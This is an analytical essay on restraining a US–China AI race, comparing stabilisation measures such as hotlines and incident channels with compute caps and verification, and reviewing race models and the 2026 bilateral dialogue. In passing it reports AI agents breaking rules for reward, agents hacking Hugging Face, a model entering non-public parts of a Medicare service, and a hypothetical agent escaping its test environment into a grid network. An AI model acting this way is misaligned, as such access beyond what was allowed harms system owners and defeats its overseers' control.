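# Stabilisation and monitoring in international AI governance

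## Two approaches to restraining an AI race between states

International AI governance covers the agreements, institutions and informal practices through which states manage artificial intelligence across borders. One of its central problems is racing, in which states speed up AI development, often at the expense of safety, because they fear a rival will get there first. Proposals for restraining a race fall roughly into two groups. *Stabilisation-oriented* proposals, such as hotlines, threats of retaliation and joint projects, aim to steady the balance between rivals and weaken their incentive to race, without necessarily limiting what either of them builds. *Monitoring-oriented* proposals aim to limit AI development, check that states comply and respond to breaches. These labels are only a way of sorting proposals, since no school of thought uses either name and many proposals do some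 of both.

The United States and China dominate the discussion because their firms are ahead of every other country's. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see three dangers in a race between the two: a state that races may lose, the race may start a war, and the winner may lose control of its AI if it builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly all cognitive work. They add that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, whereas a US congressional commission recommended in 2024 a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI. If they are right, the race is still partly an American expectation, and efforts to restrain it must avoid setting it off.

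### Compute, the input that states can count

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as those of the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Building one takes algorithms, data and *compute*, the computing power that specialised chips in data centres supply for training and running AI systems. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) explain why compute is the easiest of these to govern. Algorithms and data are easy to copy, share and steal, and in the United States a law against publishing software could conflict with the constitutional protection of speech. Chips are physical objects with a narrow supply chain. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce the most advanced ones. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026),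 the computing power used for the models it covers has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, yet almost all of it depends on chips made by one foundry in Taiwan. Training a system also takes far more compute than operating it, so fewer states and firms can build a frontier system than can use one.

Inspectors can count planes and missiles, but AI capability is much harder to measure because tests of it are imprecise and often inaccurate, as Rendall and colleagues observe. Analysts therefore count chips, usually in H100-equivalents, the unit used by both ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and the research group Epoch AI. This measure divides a chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, so a chip half as fast counts as half. Peak speed is a rough guide to useful work, but it puts different generations of chip on one scale. Outsiders can estimate the total from a distance. In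 *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that one Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia held about 81,000 H100-equivalents, based on satellite images, a model of the centre's cooling equipment, company disclosures and what is known about the chips.

Estimates of this kind can miss a lot. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds the mismatch consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

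Recent American estimates give the United States seven to nine times as much compute as China. Avi Parrack of the research organisation Forethought puts the ratio for AI at about nine to one (Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*), and the writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put it at roughly seven to one in November 2026. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering estimates a much smaller gap, with 46% of the world's capacity for the United States and 21% for China, or a little over two to one (Li (2026), in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*). His figures are for computing capacity in general, which may explain part of the difference.

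The United States has a far shorter lead in research than in hardware. Wang puts the research lead at six to nine months. Parrack puts it at a few months and warns that China could close much of it overnight by stealing or imitating American models. The hardware gap looks more durable. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. More chips also speed up research, though not in proportion. Parrack estimates that a laboratory with 3.5 times its rival's compute might work about 1.9 times as fast. An agreement that limits compute would therefore affect the area where the United States is furthest ahead.

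### Arms control as cooperation between enemies

Both approaches rest on an idea from the nuclear age. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin described arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies, who still share an interest in making war less likely and less destructive, and in spending less on preparing for it. They treated disarmament as one means among several, and left open whether the most promising arrangements would cut forces, increase some of them, or change how states deploy them.

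Making a rivalry stable is different from limiting the weapons in it. The standard example of a stabilising weapon is the submarine-based missile. An attacker cannot expect to destroy all of these missiles, so a state that has them need not fire early in a crisis, and adding a few more may make both sides safer. A limit restricts the number or kind of weapons, and can leave the rivalry as tense as before. For AI, the equivalent of a stable rivalry is a stable *strategic balance*, a distribution of power in which no rival gains by striking first or suddenly pulling ahead.

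Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), gave the classic account of why such balances are hard to keep. Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make its rivals less safe, so they arm in turn, even when nobody wants a war. The dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. With AI, the two are hard to tell apart, since the same system may serve a hospital, a factory and an army.

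Stability and limits have often depended on each other. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after any first strike, an extra warhead was worth little to either, and Emery-Xu and colleagues credit this with making the START treaties on deployed warheads possible. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 instead used limits to promote stability. It restricted missile defences on the theory that a state exposed to retaliation would not attack, and it barred each side from hiding what the other needed to monitor with satellites and sensors. Emery-Xu and colleagues give this precedent little weight, arguing that the defences of the day would not have changed the balance anyway and that the United States left the treaty once the technology began to look viable.

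### Two states, six months apart

Suppose that state A is six months ahead of state B in AI research, and that each fears the other will reach superintelligence first.

Under a stabilisation-oriented agreement, both states keep building AI, and neither sees inside the other's data centres. They open a hotline, promise to give notice of unusually large training runs and serious accidents, and tell each other which moves they would consider intolerable. The hotline and notices are *confidence-building measures*, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that help rivals understand what the other is doing. A keeps its lead but tells B that no sudden dash is coming, which B can compare with reports from its own intelligence services. A learns roughly where B stands from B's announcements and released models.

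If B now trains a very large system without telling A, it has broken a promise, but there was no limit for it to exceed. A may not notice for months. When it does, it has to respond on its own, by demanding an explanation, speeding up its own work, or carrying out whatever threat it has made. B will keep its word only as long as it expects that secretly trying to get ahead would fail or do it more harm than good.

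Under a monitoring-oriented agreement, A and B might instead agree to cap the compute either may use to train a system, declare their chips and data centres, and admit inspectors. The inspectors' work is *verification*, which means gathering and judging evidence that a party is keeping an agreement. A gives up more than B, because A must stay at the cap while B can catch up. In return, A learns how many chips B has declared and, if the inspections are good, something about how B uses them. A cannot rule out *hidden capacity*, meaning chips or data centres that B has not declared and the inspectors do not know about.

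The more chips B hides, the less time A has to respond. Suppose a decisive system takes 1.2 million chip-months to train, and B has hidden 100,000 chips. B's *secret advance*, or breakout, would take twelve months. That is A's *response window*, the time A has to detect the advance and answer it before it becomes decisive. If inspectors take five months to find the site, A has seven months left to protest, impose sanctions, restart its own programme or attack the site. If B had hidden 200,000 chips, training would take six months, and A would have only one month left after the same five-month search.

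Emery-Xu and colleagues set a similar test for any such scheme. Inspectors must be able to catch cheating before it alters the balance of power, and states must be confident that they could stop it in the time left, by conventional force if necessary. They also expect difficulty getting a state with a clear lead to sign, since it has little reason to trade that lead away. Limits should therefore be easiest to agree while each side is still unsure who would win. A cap can also reduce stability, because keeping rivals near parity may leave several of them close to building a system that would give them a decisive advantage, each tempted to cheat or skimp on safety.

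### Four options for military AI

Emery-Xu and colleagues classify forms of governance by who enforces them and whether they apply to development, spread or use. They think professional norms and national rules are useful but won't restrain a state that expects to gain a lot of power by breaking them. That leaves four options they consider potentially viable for governing states' military AI.

One option is non-proliferation with norms of use, which Emery-Xu and colleagues call NPT+ after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A few powers keep the technology, agree on how to use it, deny it to everyone else and compensate the excluded with a share of its benefits. The arrangement is monitoring-oriented towards outsiders, with export controls and checks on where chips go. It is closer to stabilisation among the members, who go on building under shared norms and need not open their laboratories.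 Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is the most feasible option because it has the strongest precedent and leaves the great powers' privileges intact. However, A and B in the example would both be members, and if each could still gain by taking risks to get ahead of the other, the arrangement would do little to restrain the race between them.

The plainest monitoring-oriented approach is intrusive monitoring, or "verifiable limits", in which states might enforce caps on each other, perhaps with a third party checking compliance. A bolder version would give an international body some control over development, so that nobody could carry out a large training run without its permission. The historical record is discouraging, as Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear case in which major powers had accepted limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The Biological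 Weapons Convention of 1972 is not a clear exception, because its signatories had nuclear weapons to fall back on. It also had no verification provisions, and the Soviet Union flagrantly violated it.

An *international monopoly* would place the most advanced AI under one jointly governed body. The model is the Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946, an American plan, never adopted, to put uranium and thorium under international control from the mine onwards. The aim is stabilisation. A and B would have no separate frontier programmes to race with, and the common project might be so far ahead that nobody thought it worth competing. Some monitoring would still be needed, probably of the chip supply, to stop a state from building a rival programme. It could be less intrusive than under a cap, because inspectors would not have to decide which of a state's training runs were permissible. A monopoly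 would also concentrate power, which one state, or a few, might capture.

The remaining option is hegemony, in which one actor pulls so far ahead that it controls the technology whether or not others consent. Emery-Xu and colleagues include it because they think it not unlikely, and they regard its ethical problems as probably the gravest of the four. It belongs to neither approach, because it involves no cooperation between potential enemies and, although an established hegemony might be stable, the prospect of one gives states a reason to race.

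Some current policy advice leans in that direction. Anthropic has described a 2028 scenario in which democracies hold a commanding lead over China, and has urged tighter controls on Chinese laboratories' access to advanced compute to bring it about. Such a lead would fall well short of hegemony, but the approach still relies on a gap between the rivals for safety, rather than on an agreement between them.

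Any eventual regime may well draw on several of these options, as Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes a related case about AI governance as a whole. It predicts a "regime complex", a collection of overlapping institutions with different members and tasks, rather than the single body that some technology leaders had called for, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. It argues that the problems are too varied and the great powers too divided for one body to handle. A drawback of overlap is that a dissatisfied state can turn to whichever forum suits it. Some practical measures would be useful under almost any arrangement. A reliable register of advanced chips could help a club of powers keep the chips from outsiders, help inspectors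 check compliance with a cap, and help an international body protect its monopoly.

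## Why states race, and what makes racing more or less dangerous

A state in a technology race has to trade safety against speed. Testing a system and fixing its faults takes time, and if a rival is close behind, the state may lose its lead in that time. The rival faces the same choice, so both may take risks that neither would take if it had no competitor. Stabilisation-oriented proposals try to weaken this incentive, and formal models help to explain what it depends on. In these models, a race can become more dangerous when rivals know more about each other's progress, which complicates the case for openness between them.

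### The first model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that much of the later work builds on.

1. Several teams, which may be laboratories or states, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, a random number between zero and some maximum.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution).
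3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The highest score wins.
4. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster.
5. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its *enmity*. At an enmity of 0 it does not care who wins, and at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

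Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone.

Suppose two states, A and B, have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2. A's capability is 1.5 and B's is 1.2. If each knows both figures, B will drop all its precautions, because A's success would be as bad for B as a disaster. B's score is then 1.2, and A can stay ahead only by cutting its safety level to 0.3, which makes the chance of disaster 70%.

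If each state knows only its own capability, each sets its safety level at half its capability. A chooses 0.75 and wins, with a 25% chance of disaster. If neither knows even its own capability, both take every precaution, because cutting corners would reduce a state's safety by at least as much as it raised its chance of winning.

Openness has the opposite effect if B is far behind. With a capability of 0.3, B could not catch A even by dropping every precaution. A knows this, so it can choose full safety without losing the race. The same formulas give the average risk over all possible pairs of capabilities.

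| What A and B know | Risk if A has 1.5 and B has 1.2 | Risk if A has 1.5 and B has 0.3 | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 70% | 0% | 42% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model, but full openness can be safer than private knowledge if enmity is low and cutting corners counts for more than skill. When enmity and maximum capability are both 0.5, for example, the calculated risk is 67% with full openness and 78% with private knowledge.

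Lower enmity between teams reduces the risk however much they know, and having fewer teams usually reduces it too. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging rivals into joint projects.

### When a small lead is enough to win

In *Racing to the Precipice* the higher score always wins, although real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add a parameter, m, for the *decisiveness* of the race, meaning how reliably a lead turns into a win. If kA and kB are the two states' scores, then

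P(A wins) = exp(m × kA) / [exp(m × kA) + exp(m × kB)]

At m = 0, A wins half the time. With a lead of 0.3, A wins 57% of the time at m = 1, 82% at m = 5 and almost always at m = 20.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly raises the chance of winning. Decisiveness also affects whether openness helps. When rivals can see each other's capabilities, the danger comes from close races. When capabilities are private, it comes largely from weak states that suspect they are behind and gamble. In one example with high enmity, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that openness is safer than private knowledge when m, their measure of decisiveness, is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. Because m has no real-world unit, governments cannot tell whether the race they are in is above or below that threshold.

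The race for the atomic bomb fits this account fairly well. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the US government could forecast the remaining work much more accurately, and it spent far more on the bomb and relatively less on safety.

Two Cold War cases show that both secrecy and openness can be harmful. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production without proving his claims. The US Air Force believed that America was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager argue that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the build-up. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, gave Americans public proof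 of a close rival and set off the space race. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, and a missile build-up is a different danger from the accident in the model.

### What rivals should reveal

Neither model supports openness or secrecy as a general rule. Disclosure should help when it shows that one state is well ahead and the other can bear to lose. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a state that is behind, and is weak or only moderately hostile, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. A wide gap is less reassuring between bitter enemies, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager cite earlier modelling in which a wide gap between such rivals raises the risk. Disclosure is most likely to do harm when rivals are close, hostile and confident that a small lead is enough to win.

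The United States and China may be in that position. The American research lead is a few months, but the gap in compute is much wider, so the effect of openness would depend on what each side disclosed. Confidence that human-level AI is near has also grown. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager cited experts who thought it was decades away, and they warned governments against hype. Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect it within a decade and that a few think it has arrived. If such confidence makes a race more decisive, the case for revealing capabilities has weakened since 2023.

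States can also reveal how careful they are, which may have a different effect. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a racing game in pairs and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, players chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but raised their risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

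Both hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered failed. Players facing a 90% maximum risk were no more careful than those facing 60%, and players' general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. They were also more likely to choose it when they had fallen behind, though the statistical support for this was weaker. The players were individuals in a game rather than governments, and a setback affected only the player who took the risk. Still, the experiment gives some reason to think that seeing a rival take precautions could calm a race, even where seeing the rival's progress would speed it up.

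Neither formal model includes agreements. A state that has accepted a limit can use information about its rival to decide whether to keep observing that limit, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager note that information plays a different role in that setting. Their results count more against revealing capabilities without a cap than against inspections that accompany one.

### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

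In the models, the main danger is an accident. Rendall and colleagues add the risks of defeat and war, and argue that racing is a poor bet even for the state that expects to win. If America raced, it might provoke China to race too and overtake it, leaving America worse off than if neither had raced.

A race could also lead to war. Military AI leaves less time for decisions in a crisis, and a nuclear power that is losing ground might hand launch decisions to a machine. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Because AI capability is hard to measure, both sides may overestimate their chances in a war. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage may attack while it still can. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan and its chip industry.

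Rendall and colleagues are cautious about how likely such an attack is. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and neither the United States nor China would lightly bomb the data centres of a nuclear-armed rival. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and evidence that a rival's AI was improving very fast might lead a state to take a similar risk.

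Losing control of advanced AI would harm every state, including the winner of a race. Developers do not yet know how to ensure that advanced AI pursues the goals they intend, which researchers call the alignment problem. A race leaves less time to solve it, draws money and staff away from safety research, and discourages rivals from working on it together. It also gives the least careful competitor the best chance of finishing first. Rendall and colleagues point out that current systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, citing investigations of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Such incidents make it harder to assume that developers will solve the alignment problem in time, though they do not show that a superintelligent system would escape control.

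Whether this danger restrains a government depends on how the government weighs it against losing the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can race or pause, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both states think the harm from losing control would be small compared with the benefit of winning, they race, especially when they are nearly level. If they expect greater harm, each will pause provided it trusts the other to do the same. If they expect even greater harm, each pauses whatever the other does. When one state is far ahead, it may pause while the other takes the risk of racing to overtake it. A joint pause is easier to sustain when the winner would gain a smaller advantage.

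Roussel and colleagues argue that racing is increasingly seen as harmful, citing expert statements and opinion polls. But polls are weak evidence of what a government will do, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration shares this concern.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues base their doubts on China's public statements and behaviour, and on the fact that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that actors associated with the United States created and promoted almost all of the story that China is in such a race. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in competitive policies. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to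 sell its powerful H200 chips to China, with conditions.

This evidence is suggestive at best. A state racing in secret would also say little in public, and China's restraint may partly reflect its shortage of chips. Other signs suggest that China may be racing. Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The London think tank Chatham House reports that China's AI investment was set to reach $98 billion in 2025, compared with $110 billion of private investment in the United States.

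China is competing in AI, but nobody has shown that its government has made superintelligence the goal. A company's roadmap is not state policy, and a government may spend heavily on AI to improve its factories and hospitals.

### Would a lead be lasting and decisive?

States have the strongest incentive to race when the winner would gain an advantage that nobody could later undo. Chatham House describes the advantage from winning in similar terms, and observes that opponents of a slowdown often cite it.

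*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) brings together arguments for this view. In one, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner claims that a lead of a few months could be decisive if there is an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly speeds up AI research. Those months could separate roughly human-level systems from far more capable ones, and he thinks the resulting military advantage would hold even against nuclear deterrents. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast of a century's technological progress in a decade. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old rate.

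Aschenbrenner also argues for winning on safety grounds. A country with a large lead could use part of it to make its AI safe, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. *Racing to the Precipice* partly supports this, since in its model a leader that is far enough ahead takes every precaution. But the lead must be wide, and the leader must want to use it for safety. Rendall and colleagues question whether Washington would. They add that the plan assumes that China would not attack first and that the United States could then intimidate or disarm it without unacceptable losses. An American monopoly might also help a would-be dictator at home.

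The lead would probably not stay wide. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that current cybersecurity cannot prevent a state from stealing AI models. A rival could also sabotage the leader's data centres, and some strategists want to use this threat as a deterrent. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months.

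Those figures are now dated, and small differences in test results are a poor guide to a period in which AI does most of the research. The American advantage in compute would matter more then, because a thief can copy a model but not the data centres that run it. A lead in software alone looks fragile, but a lead in both software and hardware might last if AI research became largely automated. The case for trying to win the race depends heavily on that possibility.

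Even a lasting lead might not be decisive, the political scientist James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. To escape nuclear deterrence, a state with AGI would have to destroy a rival's nuclear forces in one strike or build a near-perfect defence.

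Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to let a state destroy a rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or block them with a missile shield. A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons all at once, through thousands of steps that nobody could test in advance. The defender could add decoys, move its forces at random and cut its command systems off from outside networks. Even if a missile shield worked, the defender could smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with those of its adversaries, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon expects nuclear weapons to similarly protect a state that faces a rival with AGI.

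Fearon's argument assumes that the weaker state has well-protected forces and enough time to adapt them. A very sudden advance might leave that state exposed before its new defences were ready. Fearon accepts that trying to restore deterrence could create new dangers. He takes no position on AI that acts against its makers, so his argument does not address the risk of losing control. He also doubts the value of trying to define superintelligence, since by hypothesis nobody can yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable.

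Leaders' beliefs may matter as much as the technical facts. In the same collection, Karl Mueller warns that fear of a disarming strike could prompt an attack even if such a strike were impossible. Conversely, a government that trusted its nuclear deterrent should fear coming second less, which amounts to lower enmity in the models, and so have less reason to cut corners.

### Could a faster race be safer?

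Sarah Kreps argues that the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because states are unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when similar uncertainty led to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Reaching AGI sooner would leave fewer chances for miscalculation. AGI might then help governments avoid crises, for example by forecasting how a rival would react to a blockade.

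Kreps's argument assumes moderate transparency. Governments must be able to follow each other's progress through such things as published evaluations and the scale of training, though they need not see inside each other's models. A race gives them reasons to hide this information, and Kreps concedes that a state that opens up may lose out to one that does not. The policy researcher Miles Brundage takes the opposite view of speed, arguing that fierce competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and that the consequences will grow as AI becomes more capable and armed forces adopt it.

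The two also disagree about timing. Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is closer to the truth, the ambiguous period will be short anyway, and shortening it further would save little time and leave less time for testing and diplomacy. Kreps's concern about ambiguity would still stand, but governments could address it at any pace of development by exchanging evaluation results and figures on computing use. If the rivals are hostile and closely matched, though, proof that they are nearly level might make the race worse.

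## Incident channels and other confidence-building measures

In the lightest form of stabilisation, rivals leave their AI programmes as they are but share enough information that neither mistakes an accident, a test or an exercise for an attack. The United States and China began to try this in September 2026, when they agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

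Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* distinguishes measures that make a military crisis involving AI less likely from those that limit the harm if one happens. An incident channel mostly limits harm, since governments use it after something has gone wrong. A promise to keep humans in charge of weapons is closer to prevention.

### How an incident channel would work

Suppose a laboratory in state A is testing an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on its own. The agent escapes the test environment and breaks into the network of state B's electricity operator. Something similar has happened on a smaller scale. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service in June 2026, during an internal training and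 evaluation exercise. If states A and B had an incident channel, the next steps would be roughly these.

1. The laboratory notices what the agent has done, stops it and tells A's government.
2. A's government decides whether the incident is serious enough to report.
3. A tells B what happened, which systems the agent entered and what A has done about it.
4. B compares the message with its own evidence and decides whether to believe it.
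5. If B believes A, it repairs the network and may ask for technical help. If it does not, it may retaliate or put its forces on alert, and A then has to interpret that.

The laboratory may not notice the intrusion, or may keep quiet about it. A's government may also stay silent to avoid embarrassment. But the hardest step is B's decision whether to believe A, because a state that had attacked on purpose would also say it was an accident.

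A rough calculation shows how much B can learn from a notice. Suppose B has already found the intrusion and thinks there is a 30% chance that it was deliberate, before hearing anything from A. How much a notice should change that estimate depends on how often A would send one after a real accident, and how often it would send a false one after an attack.

| Chance of a notice after an accident | Chance of a notice after an attack | B's estimate that it was an attack, if A sends a notice | B's estimate if A stays silent |
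|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 10% | 63% |
| 80% | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| 10% | 5% | 18% | 31% |

The notice reassures B only if attackers would seldom send one. A can make the notice more convincing by including details that B can check, such as the times of the intrusion and the commands the agent ran. The figures also show that once B expects notices, silence looks much more like guilt, so a state that reports most of its accidents and then misses one could make matters worse. B therefore needs to know which incidents A would not report.

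Both sides must also be sure who is speaking. China-US Focus, a website on relations between the two countries, has published a warning that AI can produce large quantities of false audio, video and news to disrupt a rival's decision-making. A forged admission or denial could do a lot of damage in a crisis, which is a reason to set up a secure line beforehand.

### The September agreement

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September 2026. According to the political scientist Erica Lonergan in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), US officials suggested at the meeting a dialogue through which each country would notify the other of AI-related national security incidents. Bessent described the aim as "moving from opaque to more transparency". The Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams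 hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), was almost entirely about trade and mentioned AI only as another topic the teams had discussed.

President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published a list of outcomes. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list.

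| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | Exchanging views on the risks and benefits of SI | Exchanging views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for SI incidents | Agreed, for AI incidents |

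The two texts match closely apart from their name for the technology. The White House said that both countries had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", a change President Trump wanted because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The Chinese list still uses "AI" throughout. The Trump administration uses the new term for AI in general, so both texts probably cover the same technology. But a reader who took the American wording literally might think the channel excluded accidents with today's systems.

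Xinhua also reported that the two armed forces had agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. The memorandum is not specific to AI, but it could matter more than the AI channel if an incident involved ships, aircraft or missiles.

The leaders had different hopes for the talks. *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026) reported from the White House that Xi urged that AI stay under human control while Trump resisted curbs. The Chinese government's account of the meeting, quoted by Lonergan, includes a joint effort to prevent "the misuse and abuse of AI". Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

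### What followed in November

Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, keep the technology under human control, and set up a direct channel for promptly reporting serious incidents involving their models. EconoTimes pointed out that China's public summary had not listed these areas, so they were an American agenda that China had not publicly adopted.

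ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reported that Bessent had made no commitment to limit AI development. It also reported that in September China's foreign ministry had rejected proposals for a slowdown at the frontier, on the grounds that alarmism and hostility would hinder international efforts to govern AI.

It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place as a separate meeting. On 17 November EconoTimes reported that the governments had announced no date for one. The Korea Times had suggested in September that the phrase referred to the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met there on 19 November, but a conversation between presidents is no substitute for a session in which specialists compare testing methods. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree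 on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two agreed on "minimum guardrails" and, by Trump's account, talked about superintelligence without going into a definition.

Bessent described the most concrete result in a television interview the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and called this one of the main achievements of the trip. At one point he said the agreement covered "any military decisions", and at another that it meant "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second version is much narrower, because it would still allow an autonomous drone to choose and attack a target in a battle that a human had started.

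The Shenzhen understanding had a precedent in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, describes that agreement as the product of a year of grinding diplomacy. The Shenzhen understanding covers more than nuclear weapons, but it is also much harder to interpret. Launching a nuclear weapon is a single decision that leaders already keep for themselves, whereas conventional operations involve thousands of decisions. Some of these, such as shooting down an incoming missile, may leave a person only enough time to approve what a machine recommends.

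Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military understanding will work. The incident channel is just as vague. The White House's September fact sheet did not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes added that the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what either should do after an alert. It cited the writer Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria a government could misread a technical failure as an attack.

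### Lonergan's case that this is not arms control

Two weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, Lonergan argued that the September measures should be judged as confidence-building measures, which can at most reduce tension and the risk of accidental escalation. She did not consider them arms control, because they would not restrain AI innovation in either country or change the balance of AI power between them, and they include no means of verification or enforcement.

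A working hotline would count as arms control under Schelling and Halperin's broader definition, but Lonergan's narrower one is still helpful here because it shows what a government can and cannot expect. China could secretly train a far larger model without breaking the September agreement. If either side failed to report an accident, the other would have no inspectors to discover it and no agreed penalty to impose.

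The Shenzhen understanding fits her description less well. A promise not to let AI launch major operations restricts what a state may do, at least on paper, but neither side can check whether the other is keeping it. An outside observer cannot easily tell whether an officer made a decision or merely approved one made by AI, and a state could change its software overnight.

These measures require so little that governments can adopt them without first settling their rivalry. CNAS makes this case for talks on military AI, which it thinks could prevent accidents without unrealistic constraints on innovation. But such measures also let the race continue. Three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said after the meeting that American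 laboratories needed to keep their lead.

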